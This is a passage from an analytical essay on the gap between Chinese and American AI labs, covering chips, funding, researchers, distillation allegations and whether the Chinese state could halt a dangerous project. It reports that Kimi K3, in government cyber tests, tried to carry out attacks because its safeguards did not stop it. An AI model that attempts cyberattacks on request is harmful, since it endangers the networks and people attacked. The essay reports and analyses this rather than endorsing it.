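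Some evidence counts against the chip explanation. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Meituan, the food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage depends on price as well as ability, though, so this does not show that Chinese chips can produce a model as good as Claude. The gap has also narrowed despite four years of export controls. Labs got round some of those controls by renting chips, and they learned to get more out of the chips they had.

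Liang Wenfeng told 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. A Chinese founder can blame Washington much more safely than Beijing, so this answer is weak evidence on its own. But Liang reportedly raised DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia again in July 2026, in a talk with investors that he expected to stay private, and the delays at Moonshot and Zhipu also suggest that chips are the problem. The November rule should provide a better test. If chips matter most, Chinese releases should slow noticeably in 2027 even if Beijing treats its founders no worse than before.

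### Less money and fewer customers

DeepSeek raised roughly $23 billion in its two funding rounds of 2026, some of it from Liang himself. Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors in February 2026 and about $92 billion in its November listing. OpenAI announced in March that investors had committed $122 billion, some of it subject to later conditions. DeepSeek raised less than a fifth as much as either American company, and no other Chinese start-up lab is known to have raised as much as DeepSeek that year.

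DeepSeek probably would not have raised much more in 2026 in a country with less political risk, since investors wanted more shares than Liang would sell them. Investors also paid a high price for Zhipu's shares. CAISI (2026) reports that Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times as much. If its revenue doubles again in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, the multiple would still be about 310. Anthropic listed at around 23 times the annualised revenue that Cloutier and colleagues gave for August. Investors who seriously feared that the state would seize Zhipu would not pay such a price, although shares in a newly listed company can become expensive for many reasons.

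Political risk may have mattered more between 2021 and 2023, when venture funding for Chinese AI companies fell by two-thirds, although the crackdown was only one of several possible causes. A lab that could not buy computing power in 2022 would have been further behind when competition intensified after ChatGPT's release.

Chinese labs may find the revenue gap harder to close than the funding gap. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, roughly 600 times Zhipu's total revenue for 2025. Revenue on that scale lets a lab buy chips every month without going back to investors. Chinese labs charge less, give many of their models away and face fierce competition at home, none of which has much to do with how the state treats founders. More money would also do little for a Chinese lab that could not buy the best chips.

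### Where do the researchers work?

Many of the people who built America's lead are Chinese. MacroPolo's 2024 talent tracker covers researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States. In 2019, 11% had worked in China and 59% in the United States, so China was catching up fast. The American advantage was larger among the top 2% of researchers, of whom 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

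Chinese researchers who settled in America have mostly stayed. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Liu's 2026 report that a growing number are returning may also be right, because a small share of a large group can be a useful number of people for labs with a few hundred employees.

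DeepSeek shows that a lab can get close to the frontier without many researchers who had returned from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution (2025) studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

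A shortage of researchers probably contributes to the gap at the very top, but it is a poor explanation for delays in training large models, which depends more on computing power. Political risk could do the most harm in future by making this shortage worse. A Chinese researcher in California has a good reason to stay there if returning to China may mean having to ask permission to leave again. The 2026 controls are too recent to show up in any of these figures.

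### How much do Chinese labs owe to distillation?

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024. According to Caixin, the agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek's claims about cheap training were false because it had used synthetic data.

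The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). China's view that distillation is a normal technique has some support in Silicon Valley. In July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying. Nvidia sells chips to companies of every kind and has an interest in light regulation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American labs lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

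People who accept that Chinese labs distilled American models disagree about how much it helped. Reuters' November 2026 report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The timing of Kimi K3 suggests a limit to how much distillation can have helped it. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, and Anthropic had withdrawn it for 19 of those days. Moonshot can hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in the remaining 18 days, so Fable 5's answers could have helped only in the final stages of training. That is consistent with the agencies' account, which mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot may have used older Claude models earlier in training.

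Kimi K3's uneven abilities also fit the idea that it learned from another model's answers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how it performed in tests by the British and American government institutes. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of a target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A lab can copy only what it gets the stronger model to do, and American labs block many requests for help with hacking. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into cybersecurity, and Chinese labs can evidently improve at it,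 since 박 reported in October that DeepSeek had come second in a cybersecurity ranking.

In one sense, distillation makes the gap look smaller than it is. A distilled model's abilities are real, and customers have no reason to care where they came from. But a lab that relies on distillation needs another lab to be ahead of it, so its models are weak evidence of how fast it could advance alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic block distillation, the gap should widen. Early signs of this have appeared at Zhipu, where better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay GLM-5.5, according to one of The Business Times' sources. The chip rule took effect in the month GLM-5.5 was due, so it will be difficult to tell whether the safeguards or the rule is slowing the labs down.

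Copying isn't the only possible explanation for the rapid catch-up. Following is easier than leading because a lab that knows something is possible can avoid many dead ends. scaling01 also points out that anyone who studies the two fastest-growing Chinese labs has picked the ones whose bets succeeded.

### Did the crackdown help AI?

The rival account is that the crackdown helped AI labs by freeing up engineers and investment, and that state support may then have more than made up for political risk. Suppose an AI start-up has a 40% chance of success on its own, and that cheap computing power and official customers raise this to 50%. Even if the state then takes over one successful company in ten, the founder has a 45% chance of building a successful company and keeping it.

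Gul's description of the Chinese industry partly supports this account. Dozens of companies there make competitive models, including Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, whereas the American frontier is largely a contest between three companies. Meituan was a target of the crackdown and went on to build a leading model from Chinese parts, as Beijing would have wanted. Having so many developers also means that China does not depend on any one of them. But this could leave founders more exposed, because the government can punish one company with little harm to the country when a dozen others can replace it. Political risk may therefore be high for each founder and still do little damage to China's position.

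However, large internet companies everywhere, including Amazon and Meta, started building models after ChatGPT without a government pushing them. The timing of investment doesn't fit either. Money did leave the platform industries in 2021, as Rong and colleagues found, but funding for AI companies fell steeply over the next two years, when the redirected capital should have been arriving. The crackdown also hit the companies that sold consumer products, which is where Arenal and colleagues found that China's early progress in AI, which they credited to competition between regions for talent and capital, was strongest.

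Capital may have been less important than people. A researcher could test this with employment histories, though nobody seems to have published such a study. The researcher would match engineers who worked in January 2021 for companies in the industries that the crackdown affected with similar engineers in other Chinese industries, then count how many in each group had joined AI companies by November 2022, when the launch of ChatGPT gave engineers everywhere a reason to move. If far more engineers from the affected industries had moved, the crackdown probably led some of them to do so. The same count for American internet engineers would show how many might have moved anyway.

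DeepSeek's staff are weak evidence against the idea that the crackdown moved talent from platform companies to AI labs. Liang has said that he hires mainly recent graduates and people with only a few years of experience, so the lab cannot owe much to veterans of Alibaba or Ant. But some of those graduates might have joined a platform company if the crackdown had not happened, and only a study that included students' job choices would show this.

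### Could the Chinese state slow a dangerous project?

The Chinese government stopped a $34 billion share sale two days before trading was due to begin, so it could presumably also stop a lab from training a model it thought dangerous. Some observers find this reassuring. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024 how worry about catastrophic AI risks had spread from Chinese scientists into Party documents. If the leadership came to share that worry and acted on it, no Chinese founder could block the action by suing, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon acted against it, or by funding a rival politician.

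However, the leaders would have to notice a problem in time. Zhang's theory of Chinese regulation predicts long periods of laxity, in which bad news is slow to reach the top, followed by a harsh campaign. That pattern would be dangerous for a technology whose first serious accident might be its worst. The case of He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, fits the theory quite well. The authorities stepped in only after he had announced the births, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Fear of punishment may make the delay worse, since a founder who discovers something alarming in a model has less reason to tell officials if they might take the company away.

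China's existing controls also mostly target other dangers. Registration does not cover training or internal use, and its tests focus on politics and other sensitive subjects. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights a few days later, and no government can recall weights once a lab has published them.

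Other writers expect state power to speed up the race. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the Chinese leadership realises it is falling behind and merges its companies' researchers and chips into one national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Party would make an all-out effort once it understood what was at stake. Both are forecasts by people outside the Chinese government, and Beijing had not merged its labs by December 2026. But its travel and export controls suggest that it sees the labs as a national asset, and governments rarely slow the development of an asset that their main rival is also building.

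*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a theoretical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, helps show where the two views differ. In the model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. A state that merged its labs would reduce the number of teams. If it did so to beat America, it would probably also increase hostility between the remaining teams, and the total danger could rise or fall.

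So far neither government has used its power over labs to slow the overall pace. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries kept racing despite voicing concern about the risks. Washington withdrew two of Anthropic's models for 19 days, which shows that a state can stop a release quickly without being authoritarian. But a government that halts only its own labs gives the other country time to catch up, and Chinese leaders who believe they are a few months behind have less reason than American ones to halt their labs first.
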